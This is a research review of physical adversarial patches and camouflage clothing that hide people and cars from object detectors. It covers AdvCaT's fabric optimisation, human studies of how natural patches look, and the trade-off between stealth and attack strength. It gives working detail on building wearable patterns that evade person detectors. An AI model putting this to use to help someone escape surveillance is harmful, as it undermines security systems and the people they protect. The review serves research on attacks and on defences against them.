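Clothing has an advantage because camouflage prints are a common fashion and don't have to match their surroundings. AdvCaT, a method by Hu, Chu and colleagues, imitates "digital" camouflage, which consists of small rectangles in a few colours, grouped into irregular patches. Its objective contains no term for human perception. As with the GAN search, the disguise comes from restricting the patterns the optimiser can produce.

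Each colour $i$ has a set of control points $b_{ij}$ on the fabric, and the optimiser moves these points around. A pixel at position $x$ gets colour $k$ with probability

$$p_k(x) = \frac{w_k(x)}{\sum_i w_i(x)} \qquad w_i(x) = \sum_j \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x - b_{ij}\|}{\alpha}\Big)$$

so the nearest points have the most influence. If the only green point is at a distance of 1, the only brown one at a distance of 2, and $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 0.37 and 0.14 and the pixel is green with a probability of 73%. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the nearest point always wins, and the fabric divides into patches with sharp borders.

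To choose one colour per pixel, the program adds a random number to the logarithm of each colour's probability and takes the highest total. In the example, the program picks brown if brown's random number exceeds green's by more than 1. During training, a smooth approximation of this choice supplies gradients. The attack lets the optimiser control part of each "random" number, and a setting $\lambda$ determines how much. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 turns a weak attack that looks like typical camouflage into a strong one that looks strange. The researchers settled on 0.7. The objective is the detector's confidence in the person plus a term that pushes control points of the same colour apart, so that the patches don't become too small.

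A rigid 3D model is not enough for clothing, because cloth stretches. Shifting the colours on the UV map should imitate stretching, but the map consists of separate pieces, so a shift can move colours from the back of the shirt onto the sleeves. To prevent this, Hu, Chu and colleagues made a second map that joins the pieces at the seams. Their program distorts positions on the joined map, then looks up the colours on the original map, which the researchers can still print and sew. The program also bends the 3D figure.

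The next table gives success rates against Faster R-CNN for simulated people seen from all sides. The researchers tiled the older patches over the whole outfit. An attack succeeds if no confident box has an IoU with the person of at least 0.1 (second column) or 0.5 (third column).

| Clothes | IoU limit 0.1 | IoU limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| GAN dogs, tiled | 43.7% | 67.4% |
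| Cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues, tiled | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Earlier repeating texture from the same laboratory | 21.7% | 100.0% |
| AdvCaT | 99.2% | 99.5% |

The repeating texture appears to work perfectly at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5 but poorly at 0.1. The detector still detected the person but drew a badly fitting box, which counts as a miss at 0.5. A guard watching the screen would still see the box. Published success rates for whole-body textures can therefore be misleading unless the threshold is reported with them.

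For the physical test, the researchers printed the pieces on fabric and had them made into T-shirts and trousers. Three actors turned slowly in front of a camera 3 metres away, indoors and outdoors, giving 192 frames for each outfit. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer of the optimised outfit in 86% of frames, with almost the same result in both settings. It missed the wearer in 19% of frames when the outfit was optimised without the cloth distortions, and in none when the camouflage was random, which shows that an arbitrary camouflage print is not enough to confuse the detector.

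The conditions still favoured the attack. The actors were all between 175 and 178 cm tall, the pattern was tested on the detector it was designed to fool, and the researchers report high success only at distances below 4 metres. The patterns also transferred unevenly to other detectors. In simulation, the pattern for Faster R-CNN hid people from the closely related Mask R-CNN in 92% of images, but from YOLOv3 in only 28% and from YOLOv2 in 18%. A pattern made for YOLOv3 succeeded in at most 27% of images against any other detector.

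AdvCaT did fairly well when 93 people rated pictures of T-shirts for naturalness from 1 to 7. It scored 4.9, while two shirts with ordinary textures scored 5.1 and 6.1. All five other adversarial patterns scored significantly lower than AdvCaT. But the raters saw only T-shirts, while the actors also wore matching trousers, and a full camouflage outfit is more noticeable in most cities than a T-shirt.

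## Do people find these patches inconspicuous?

Raters judged how natural AdvCaT's T-shirt looked, but "natural", the word most papers use, can mean at least four things: the pattern looks like a real picture, it suits the object it appears on, it doesn't draw the eye, or it wouldn't make an onlooker suspect an attack.

Suppose an attacker puts the same generated picture of a dog on a T-shirt and on a car door. If the generator works well, the picture looks real in both places. On a busy street, the shirt would get little attention and the door a good deal more, because pictures of dogs are common on shirts but rare on car doors. Few people would suspect an attack in either case, since a dog on a car door has an innocent explanation, such as a dog-grooming business. If the dog has a melted face, the picture doesn't look real, but someone across the road may not notice.

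Sharif and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous if nobody at the scene or watching the camera feed notices that an attack is under way. Most attacks in this field aim to produce a convincing picture instead. *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022) criticises AdvCam, Universal Physical Camouflage and similar methods because people can still easily see their patterns on the finished object, though the patterns may look natural in themselves.

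The most detailed evidence comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, a different group from the one behind the FPA car texture. In one of their smaller tests, described in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World*, they showed 28 people ten pictures, two at a time. Half the participants chose the picture that looked more natural by itself, and they preferred a flower, a bird and a cat. The other half chose the one that would look more natural on a car, and they preferred the cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu. In interviews, participants said they had thought more about a picture's meaning when judging it for a car, and more about its structure when judging it by itself. Participants only imagined the pictures on a car, so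 the test shows what people expect to look natural there, not how they would react to a painted car.

### How often researchers tested the claim

Li and colleagues also surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found that 20 claimed their attack looked natural or was stealthy. The share grew from 7 of 22 papers before 2020 to 13 of 26 afterwards. Of the 20, 11 ran no experiment to support the claim and five tested it on people. Eleven papers, some of them already counted here, argued that their pattern closely imitated a natural image, but that doesn't show that the image would look normal on a car or a shirt.

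These counts are approximate. The supplement's table lists no test for at least 13 of the 20. It also lists Sharif and colleagues' generated eyeglass frames as not claimed to look natural, although 301 people had rated the frames for realism. The number of human studies should therefore be at least six, but most claims still went untested.

The five human studies in the survey also measured different things. MeshAdv, a 2019 attack on 3D objects, asked people to identify the altered object. This tests only whether the object is recognisable, so a car in garish colours would pass. Doan and colleagues asked people to choose the most natural of several patches and to compare the team's flower patches with real images. The five also include Hu and colleagues' study of GAN-generated dog patches.

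To test AdvCam, Duan and colleagues showed 130 online raters one image at a time and asked whether it was "natural and realistic". Across 1,953 answers, raters judged AdvCam's images natural and realistic 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for images with slight changes to every pixel and 19.0% for images with the conspicuous sticker of Brown and colleagues. The test had no unaltered photographs, but the slightly changed images are close to a control, and AdvCam's images did as well. This is good evidence that the altered photographs looked plausible on a screen.

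*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) reports a study in which 106 people looked at rendered cars, chose what each camouflage depicted from eight answers that included "I cannot tell what it is", and rated its naturalness from 1 to 10. The paper's own attack did best, with 49.6% for recognition and 60.4% for naturalness. MeshAdv reached 43.4% for naturalness, Universal Physical Camouflage 40.6% and CAMOU 39.6%. The paper describes the 60.4% as the share of people who found the camouflage natural, but it doesn't explain how it converted ratings on a ten-point scale into that share. The figure may instead be an average score of about 6 out of 10.

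### Rating 2,688 pictures of cars

Li and colleagues built a larger test, the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) data set. They rendered a car in the CARLA simulator with seven surfaces. The plain car and a car painted with one of ten ordinary pictures were harmless. The other five surfaces carried attacks: CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, Universal Physical Camouflage and Dual Attention Suppression. Only the last three constrain their pattern with a natural image.

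Each of the seven surfaces appeared at a crossroads and in a car park, by day and by night, from eight directions, at four camera pitches and at distances of 5, 8 and 10 metres, which gives 2,688 images. The pitches run from 22.5 to 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, a standard classifier recognised none of the plain cars, presumably because the camera looked straight down on them. Much of the data set therefore shows cars from well above, which is the view from a drone or a high window rather than a pedestrian's view.

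The researchers recruited 126 people on campus, with an average age of 22. Each person saw 320 images for 2.5 seconds each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. After each image, the screen went dark and the person rated the image from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The instructions asked whether the picture was "natural and beautiful" in a real-world setting, so an ordinary but ugly car could have received a lower rating.

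Participants agreed with each other only weakly. Their intraclass correlation was 0.22, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and values close to 0 mean almost none. It rose to 0.34 after the researchers dropped the ratings that fitted least well with the rest, as one would expect from dropping those ratings. Each image kept at least ten ratings, and averaging them removes much of the disagreement. Still, "natural" evidently meant different things to different people, and several participants said in interviews that they had used vague criteria or wavered between two scores.

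The best-rated attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for the plain car. MeshAdv doesn't use a natural image, and all three attacks that do scored lower. Dual Attention Suppression also scored below MeshAdv, although it had beaten MeshAdv by 17 points in its own study two years earlier. At least three researchers worked on both papers, so rivalry between groups doesn't explain the reversal. The order could have changed because the new study showed each surface under 384 combinations of place, light, angle and distance, or because the older attacks had to be recreated.

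The harmless painted cars would make the fairest comparison, because they carry the same kinds of pictures as the attacks. The 1.16-point gap between MeshAdv and the plain car could come partly from people's dislike of any unusual paintwork. Li and colleagues plot the painted cars' ratings but give no average for them.

### Why the same attack gets different scores

The choice of picture made a modest difference. Of the ten pictures, a cat looked most natural on the car. Replacing the original picture with the cat raised the average rating by 8.1% for Universal Physical Camouflage (originally a bird), 6.0% for AdvCam (Pikachu) and 5.0% for Dual Attention Suppression (a smiling face).

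Viewing conditions mattered much more, changing ratings by up to 34.73%. An increase of that size would raise MeshAdv's rating from 2.77 to 3.73, not far below the plain car's average. However, the plain car would probably also be rated higher in those conditions. Cars looked more natural in good light and from further away. The angle also had a significant effect, but the paper and its supplement use "pitch" and "yaw" inconsistently, so it is hard to tell which view made the cars look most natural. Whether the car stood at a crossroads or in a car park made no significant difference, as expected, since cars belong in both.

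These conditions didn't affect all attacks equally. Universal Physical Camouflage scored higher than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam scored higher at 10 metres and from two of the eight directions. Someone comparing the two could therefore get either result by choosing where to put the camera, even if the conditions were identical for both. Most surveys of patches use one or a few pictures per method, so they probably have the same problem.

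To prevent this, Li and colleagues suggest a standard set of ten images per attack, chosen so that the ranking stays the same as in the full data set. The images show the car at a crossroads in daylight, 5 metres away, from five directions and at only the two steepest camera pitches, 67.5 and 90 degrees. The set would help researchers compare attacks consistently, but few onlookers ever see a car from these viewpoints.

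Eye tracking showed that people gave lower ratings to images in which their gaze was concentrated in one place or stayed more on the vehicle. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could optimise patterns to lead the gaze elsewhere. Dual Attention Suppression is already designed to escape human attention, but people looked at it no differently from the other attacks.

Distance may be a simpler explanation for the link between gaze and ratings. A nearby car fills more of the image, so more of the gaze lands on it, and nearby cars also got lower ratings. The paper doesn't report the link separately for each distance. Participants also looked at each image knowing they would have to rate it.

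### Replacing the raters with a model

Collecting 40,320 ratings is expensive, so Li and colleagues trained a network called Dual Prior Alignment (DPA) to predict them. The network turns an image into a list of features $f$ and compares it with five learned lists, $z_1$ to $z_5$, one for each rating:

$$p_\ell = \frac{\exp(\cos(f, z_\ell))}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}\exp(\cos(f, z_k))} \qquad \hat y = \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \ell\, p_\ell$$

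Here $p_\ell$ is the predicted share of people who would give the rating $\ell$, and $\hat y$ is the predicted average. If the five shares are 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the predicted average is 0.15 + 0.50 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 2.85.

Training minimises the sum of three errors. The first is the squared difference between the predicted and real average ratings. The second, with a weight of 8, compares the predicted and real shares of people giving each rating, so the network learns to distinguish an image that everyone rates 3 from one that splits people between 1 and 5. The third, with a weight of 3, compares the parts of the image that influenced the prediction with the parts that people looked at. Without this term, networks often based their scores on irrelevant background details.

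The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted order of the images and their order in people's ratings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the order tends to be reversed. The photographs show a toy car with paper patterns stuck to it. SSIM and LPIPS are standard measures of how similar two images are.

| Method | Simulated images | Surfaces left out of training | Photographs of a toy car |
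|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Best other network trained on the same ratings | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.27 |

Most of DPA's success comes from the ratings it was trained on. Other networks trained on them do almost as well, while the best network trained only on ordinary image-quality data reached a correlation of only 0.27. But DPA is weakest on new attacks, which are missing from its training data, and on printed ones, which have to be judged from photographs. These are the cases where researchers would most want to use it. Its correlation on photographs is 0.43, so it would often put two of them in the wrong order.

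Its scores are also hard to read as absolute ratings. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the formula as printed can only give averages between about 1.9 and about 4.1, however people rate the image.

Li and colleagues advise against using SSIM and LPIPS to measure the naturalness of physical attacks, although they consider SSIM the best substitute if DPA isn't available. Another group led by a Li, which developed the FPA car texture, relied on SSIM because it considered human studies too subjective. SSIM can show whether a sand-coloured car resembles the desert, but not whether people would take it for a normal car.

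An attacker can also add DPA's score to the objective. When Li and colleagues did this with Dual Attention Suppression, 11 new participants rated the textures about 19% higher than the original. These human ratings were essential because an optimiser that can fool a detector might also fool the rating model.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies still use different questions. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) had 32 people rate images of traffic signs. Its attack disguises its changes as damage to the signs, and the altered signs scored close to real ones. The study addresses two common faults by including real signs for comparison and not telling participants which method had produced each image.

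*Seeing Isn't Believing* sets a much lower standard. It counts a patch as realistic if at least eight of ten people think it blends naturally into the scene, without unnatural colours. A patch that everyone accepts gets the same result as one that a fifth of people reject, and ten raters are too few to tell the two apart reliably.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) has the most carefully worded survey. Its method, DiffSign, makes posters that a detector reports as a stop sign or a speed limit but people see as something else, such as a panda. The researchers asked 121 people whether an image was likely to appear in daily life, avoiding words like "adversarial" or "malicious" that might make them suspicious.

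| Image | "Likely to appear in daily life" | "There is a real stop sign in this image" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | not reported | 90% |
| DiffSign | 41% | 21% |
| Older generated sign with the word STOP | 63% | 68% |
| Older generated sign without the word | 18% | 26% |
| Sign optimised pixel by pixel | 12% | 21% |

DiffSign did better than most of its rivals, but a majority of participants still didn't expect to see such an image in daily life. The older sign with the word STOP looks the most ordinary because most people take it for a stop sign, which defeats the purpose of this kind of attack. The 41% figure is also hard to interpret without one for harmless posters, since a real poster of a panda on a red octagon might not score much higher.

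*IAP* (2025) showed pairs of images to 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom knew about adversarial attacks, and asked which image in each pair had been altered. They found IAP's patch in 4.2% of cases and a conventional one in 94.5%. That is impressive given that they were looking for an attack, but IAP makes its patch nearly imperceptible, so the result doesn't show whether people would take a visible patch for something ordinary.

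Several papers use software to rate how patches look. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, uses a score based on CLIP. It tested eight patches per method in the same ten scenes and also scored the scenes without a patch, a control that many human studies lack. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) had a language model rate its infrared patches, but treats the result only as a sanity check on how they look up close. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, human raters and the language model GPT-6.1 Sol both ranked the paper's logos above those of the other attacks. Their agreement is encouraging, but a ranking among attacks can't show how far the best one falls short of an ordinary logo.

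The next table groups the rating studies by the conclusions their answers can support. It omits a few smaller surveys that asked about patches on their own, which belong in the same group as the GAN dogs.

| Study | People | What they did | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues (eyeglasses) | 301 | Called frames real or computer-made | Real picture or design |
| Hu and colleagues (GAN dogs) | 48 | Marked patches that looked natural | Real picture |
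| Lin and colleagues (diffusion dogs) | 114 | Judged whether patches looked natural | Real picture |
| Duan and colleagues | 130 | Judged whether whole images looked natural | Real picture, fit |
| *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* | 106 | Named and scored car camouflage | Real picture, fit |
| Hu and colleagues (AdvCaT) | 93 | Scored T-shirts side by side | Fit |
| Li and colleagues | 126 | Scored cars while a device tracked their eyes | Fit, attention |
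| *Adversarial Wear and Tear* | 32 | Rated worn traffic signs | Fit |
| *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* | 121 | Said whether an image was likely in daily life | Fit |
| *Seeing Isn't Believing* | 10 | Judged whether a patch blended in | Fit, attention |
| *IAP* | 28 | Looked for the attacked image | Suspicion, on request |

### Noticing without being asked

These studies all asked participants to judge images. A passer-by may never look at a stranger's shirt long enough to see that the dog on it has five legs. As with the eyeglass frames, the ratings probably exaggerate how often people would notice something wrong, but a picture on a screen can also hide flaws such as shiny paper or peeling edges. A direct test would show people a patch among other things, for instance on a passer-by in a video, and ask afterwards what they remembered.

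Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, came closest to this. They surveyed 100 car owners in the United States without telling them that any of the images showed an attack. Participants first saw clean and altered versions of a stop sign and a road. The altered sign carried an adversarial pattern, and the altered road had a patch that looked like dirt. People clearly saw the difference and were less sure that the altered images showed a stop sign or clear lane markings.

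Each participant then watched an 11-second simulation. In one version, a self-driving car drove past the altered stop sign without stopping. In the other, it swerved on the dirty road and hit a truck. Participants described what happened in their own words and then rated possible causes, one of which was a deliberate attack. On average, they didn't believe an attack caused either failure. The researchers think people drew on their own experience of driving, in which a dark patch on the road means ice or water.

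So people can notice that something looks odd without suspecting an attack, even when a car fails in front of them. The pattern on the stop sign wasn't made to look natural, which suggests an attacker may need less disguise than the naturalness ratings imply. But the study involved signs and roads, not clothes, and the participants were ordinary drivers, only eight of whom had any experience with autonomous driving. A security guard who knows about adversarial patches would probably be harder to fool.

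People may also fail to suspect an attack because they overestimate the technology. In *Human perception of AI capabilities at classifying perturbed roadway signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that participants thought AI was worse than they were at recognising road signs, but still overestimated how well it would recognise maliciously altered ones. Someone who thinks the camera can read a defaced sign is likely to take the alteration for mere vandalism. The attack can still fail, because a road crew that mistakes it for graffiti will clean or replace the sign anyway.

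## Does looking natural weaken the attack?

Hu and colleagues argue that making a patch look natural inevitably costs it some strength. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) still describes this trade-off for patches worn on clothing, where the strong ones often have high contrast. Guesmi's group argues that optimising pixels directly sacrifices less strength than searching a GAN does.

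### Why a natural patch might be weaker

Hu and colleagues argue that a more natural patch has fewer weaknesses to exploit in the detector. In their account, an adversarial patch contains patterns that the detector responds to strongly, although they should not affect its output. Training on large collections of photographs teaches the detector to ignore most natural distortions, and a more natural patch is closer to those distortions.

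The argument's weak point is its claim about training. Photograph collections contain many dogs and many people, but few people with a large dog's head across their chest. A detector with a "dog" class has also learned to respond to dogs rather than disregard them. Even good models make mistakes on unaltered photographs, which is why Doan and colleagues expected to find attacks among ordinary-looking flowers. The argument therefore makes it likely that looking natural weakens a patch, but it doesn't prove that this is unavoidable or show how large the effect is.

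Optimisation gives a simpler reason. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all patches that the attacker could print, $\mathcal{N}$ the smaller set of those that look natural, and $L(P)$ the detection score that remains with patch $P$. Then

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{N}} L(P) \;\ge\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{A}} L(P)$$

because every natural patch is also available to an attacker who doesn't care about appearance. The two sides can be equal, so a disguise might cost nothing. The rule also applies only to the detector and images used in the optimisation, and only if both searches find the best patch available to them. An invented example with four patches shows what can happen otherwise.

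| Patch | Looks natural | Score on detector A | Score on detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 1 | No | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Noise 2 | No | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Dog 1 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Dog 2 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An attacker who optimises on detector A picks Noise 1 if appearance doesn't matter and Dog 1 if it does, so the disguise weakens the attack by 0.05. But on detector B, Dog 1 is much stronger than Noise 1. A constraint can improve transfer like this if it rules out patterns that exploit a quirk of one detector. And if the unconstrained search gets stuck at Noise 2, Dog 1 appears stronger even on detector A. When a published natural patch beats a conspicuous one, the reason could be either better transfer or a poor unconstrained search.

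### Five patches and ten people

To show the trade-off, Hu and colleagues made five patches whose latent vectors had different largest values, which their clipping limit is meant to control. Ten people ranked the patches by how natural they looked. Patches with larger latent values looked less natural and were stronger attacks, lowering YOLOv4-tiny's AP more.

This is cleaner evidence than a comparison between different methods, since all five patches came from the same procedure. But five patches are few, and the ranking doesn't show how much they differ in naturalness. The latent values may also partly reflect how long the search ran, because a longer search tends to find a stronger patch and to move further from its starting point. Hu and colleagues see the same trade-off in their three anime-face patches, but they report only AP for these, not naturalness scores.

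In most other methods with an adjustable disguise, a more natural look also weakens the attack. A second round of optimisation made the BadPatch designs stronger and less recognisable, and AdvCaT's camouflage became stranger as its optimiser was given more control. The size of the effect varies a great deal, though. When Lin and colleagues dropped the prompt that kept their diffusion patch looking like a dog, the detector's AP fell by only a quarter of a percentage point.

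### Dogs, grey squares and a conspicuous patch

The most cited comparison comes from Hu and colleagues' main test, on the INRIA photographs. The table gives the AP that remains after each attack, starting from 100%. Thys and colleagues optimised their conspicuous patch on YOLOv2, and Huang and colleagues optimised their method, Universal Physical Camouflage (UPC), on Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | Grey patch | Dog made for this detector | Dog made for YOLOv2 | Conspicuous patch | UPC |
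|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 48.6% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 22.5% | 54.4% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5% | 10.0% | 32.1% | 8.7% | 63.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5% | 22.6% | 50.6% | 12.9% | 64.2% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7% | 8.7% | 24.9% | 3.3% | 57.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5% | 42.5% | 52.5% | 39.4% | 61.9% |

On YOLOv4-tiny, AP is 64.74% with a grey patch, 8.67% with the dog patch and 3.25% with the conspicuous patch. Compared with the grey patch, the dog patch lowers AP by 56 points and the conspicuous patch by 61, so the dog patch has about 91% of the conspicuous patch's effect. This comparison may understate how much looking natural weakens the attack, because AP can't fall below zero and so no patch could have beaten the dog patch by more than 8.67 points.

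YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 leave more room for a difference, and the dog patch trails the conspicuous patch by 12.4 points on YOLOv3 and 9.7 on YOLOv4. It has 76% of the conspicuous patch's effect on YOLOv3 and 82% on YOLOv4. Part of the YOLOv3 gap comes from a poor search for the patch, since the dog patch made for YOLOv3-tiny closes about half the gap when used on YOLOv3.

The comparison also favours the dog patches. Each dog patch in the third column was made for the detector it is tested on, while the conspicuous patch was made for YOLOv2 and is still more effective in every row. A conspicuous patch made for each detector would probably have widened most of the gaps. Hu and colleagues also say they optimised their own patches further after the first version of the article, and they report no such extra work on the conspicuous patch.

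Comparing two patches made for the same detector is fairer, and the table includes such a pair for YOLOv2. On YOLOv2, the dog patch is 10 points weaker than the conspicuous patch. On the five other detectors, the dog patch leaves an average AP of 40.7%, compared with 17.4% for the conspicuous patch and 66.9% for a grey one. Its effect on those detectors is only about half that of the conspicuous patch, so requiring a natural look made transfer worse in this test.

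UPC did no better than a grey patch on Faster R-CNN, with 61.87% against 61.54%, even though Huang and colleagues had optimised it on a version of that detector. The test used one of UPC's patterns as a single patch, but UPC covers a person in up to eight places, and in Huang and colleagues' own simulation it was much weaker with patterns in only three. It also transferred poorly to a second version of Faster R-CNN. The test is a fair way to find out which design suits the front of a T-shirt, but it doesn't measure how much looking natural weakens an attack.

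### The same patches spread over a whole body

Lian and colleagues tested UPC under better conditions in their simulator benchmark. They found that patches on only the front of a figure lost much of their effect when the camera moved round it, so they extended each pattern over the entire surface. They tested every attack in the same scenes, with ten kinds of weather, eight directions, five distances and two camera heights.

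The next table shows AP for people. The baseline is low because many of the scenes are hard even without an attack. The repeating texture is an earlier design from the laboratory that developed AdvCaT.

| Detector | No attack | GAN dog | UPC | Conspicuous patch (Thys and colleagues) | Repeating texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 54.1% | 42.5% | 41.6% | 43.2% | 34.1% |
| YOLOv7 | 46.3% | 34.3% | 44.6% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
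| YOLOv8 | 43.4% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.5% |
| DETR | 55.3% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 34.3% |
| Deformable DETR | 47.5% | 38.9% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 28.6% |
| DAB-DETR | 44.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% | 33.6% | 27.6% |

UPC was far behind on a T-shirt, but here it is about as effective as the other two patches on Faster R-CNN. It is more effective than the conspicuous one on two of the three transformer-based detectors at the bottom of the table. The GAN dog beats the conspicuous patch in five of the six rows. On DINO, another transformer-based detector, the dog lowers AP to 28.3%, compared with 37.8% for the conspicuous patch.

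This reverses the order on the INRIA photographs but doesn't refute the optimisation argument. The attackers had mostly optimised these patches on older detectors, so the benchmark measures how well the patches transfer, and a constraint may help with that. Most of the differences between the dog and the conspicuous patch are also small. The dogs from the GAN search varied widely in how well they transferred, so another dog could have given a different result. The repeating texture also has an advantage because its designers intended it to cover a whole surface.

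Other natural-looking designs did badly. AdvCaT's camouflage, which had hidden almost every simulated person from Faster R-CNN in its own test, left that detector's AP at 53.4%, hardly below the 54.1% without an attack. The patch from *DAP* raised YOLOX's AP slightly, from 44.8% to 46.0%. Results vary so much among natural-looking patches that how natural a patch looks is a poor guide to how well it does in this benchmark. How well its design suits the 3D figure and the detector seems to matter more.

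### When the attacker targets newer detectors

Natural patches do less well in a benchmark of defences. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, optimised patches directly on 11 detectors with 13 attack methods, then pasted them into photographs from INRIA and COCO. Without any defence, the five attacks they highlight left the following AP for people, apparently averaged over the detectors.

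| Attack | Kind | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | Conspicuous | 33.9% |
| T-SEA | Conspicuous | 36.6% |
| Repeating texture | Conspicuous | 44.4% |
| Diffusion patch of Lin and colleagues | Naturalistic | 71.2% |
| GAN search | Naturalistic | 73.5% |

Even the weakest conspicuous attack is 27 points ahead of the better natural one. No other comparison here shows a natural look weakening an attack this much. The gap is also hard to reconcile with the original results. In the INRIA test by Hu and colleagues, the dog patches reduced average AP to 22% on the six detectors they were made for, and the conspicuous patch reduced it to 15%. In the new benchmark, AP is about 52 points higher than in that test for the GAN search, but only 19 points higher for the conspicuous method.

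Harder photographs, newer detectors or smaller patches could affect natural patches more than conspicuous ones. The benchmark's version of the GAN search may also have been weaker than the original. Miao and colleagues got similarly weak patches when they re-ran it, and other groups found that the result depends on the starting vector. The listed results don't include a grey patch. On the easier INRIA test, grey patches left AP at a similar level, so the natural patches in the benchmark may have done little more than cover part of each person.

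The same benchmark suggests that newer YOLO models are harder to attack, even with full access to the model. Without defenses, AP averaged over attacks is 21.7% for YOLOv2, 28.4% for YOLOv3, 40.0% for YOLOv4, 46.0% for YOLOv5 and 65.1% for YOLOv7. But Deformable DETR, which is transformer-based and newer than YOLOv2, had the lowest AP, at 4.6%. In the simulator tests by Lian and colleagues, which mostly used patches made for other detectors, the strongest attack reduced the same type of detector's AP only from 47.5% to 28.6%. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that patches made for this detector lower its AP far more than patches made for other detectors.

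Thirteen attacks on 11 detectors would give 143 kinds of patch, but the data set contains 94, so these averages may include a different mix of attacks for each detector. YOLOv7 could look more robust than it is if natural patches make up a larger share of its total.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports a smaller gap on recent YOLO models. The GAN search left AP at 19.8% on YOLOv5, 25.5% on YOLOv8 and 24.1% on YOLOv9, while the method of Thys and colleagues left it at 13.4%, 16.2% and 15.8%. The natural-looking patches were weaker by 6 to 9 points, compared with 12.4 and 9.7 points on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 in 2021.

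Gaps of 6 to 9 points are about as large as the differences between articles' results for the same method. The conspicuous method leaves YOLOv3 at 13.9% in this comparison and 22.5% in the 2021 one, but it leaves YOLOv4 at 19.7% here and 12.9% in 2021. The two articles report identical figures for the GAN search on the five older detectors they both tested, so the researchers probably copied the 2021 figures and didn't run the method again.

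The paper's own attack, TriPatch, beats both, with an AP of 6% to 7% on the three recent detectors. It does so despite a mild constraint on appearance:

$$L_{app} = (\mu - 0.5)^2 + \max(0,\, \sigma_{min} - \sigma) + \lambda\,\|\nabla P\|^2$$

where $\mu$ is the patch's average brightness, $\sigma$ measures how much the brightness varies, and the last term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. A softly mottled pattern of medium brightness satisfies all this without looking like anything in particular, so TriPatch doesn't show that a naturalistic patch can be equally strong. It does show that a better attack objective can more than make up for a mild constraint. For the same reason, the gap between a natural patch and a conspicuous one from another paper doesn't isolate the cost of the disguise.

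### The missing ordinary dog

The 2021 comparison included three controls. On YOLOv4-tiny, AP was 64.7% with a grey patch, 59.7% with a white patch and 75.7% with random noise. The results don't include an unoptimised dog image from the same generator, which would show how much of the effect comes from the image itself and how much from the optimisation.

Later groups ran this control. In tests by Lin and colleagues and by Miao and colleagues, unoptimised pictures harmed detection about as much as a grey patch would be expected to. The unaltered reference picture in the BadPatch tests did somewhat more harm. So on a flat patch, an ordinary picture does only a little damage, and most of the effect of the optimised dog patches comes from the optimisation.

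The whole-body results are less clear. On DETR, the two natural-looking patterns, the GAN dog and UPC, left AP more than 10 points lower than the conspicuous patch did. Both may contain adversarial features that happen to transfer well to DETR, or a body covered with pictures of animals might confuse this detector even if the pictures weren't optimised. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because its control is random noise, which leaves DETR at 49.7%. Testing an outfit printed with ordinary generated dogs could show which is right.

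### What a fair comparison would require

To measure how much looking natural weakens a patch, one would have to change only the patch's appearance. Size is the most obvious thing to hold constant. In the test by Hu and colleagues, enlarging the dog patch from 0.20 to 0.25 of the person's scale lowered YOLOv4-tiny's AP by 11 points, twice the gap between the dog patch and the conspicuous patch on the same detector. Both patches should also appear in the same place in the same photographs and go through the same random transformations in training.

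Each patch should target the same detector, and researchers should report transfer to other detectors separately. A white-box test shows how much having to look natural weakens the attack when the attacker knows the target detector, while a transfer test shows whether it helps or hurts when the attacker doesn't.

Equal effort is harder to define, because the same number of optimisation steps isn't enough if one search gets stuck more easily than the other. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports similar results from four random starts for its directly optimised patch, while the GAN search is sensitive to its starting vector. Researchers could give each method the same total amount of computation, counting repeated starts, and report the spread of results as well as the best one.

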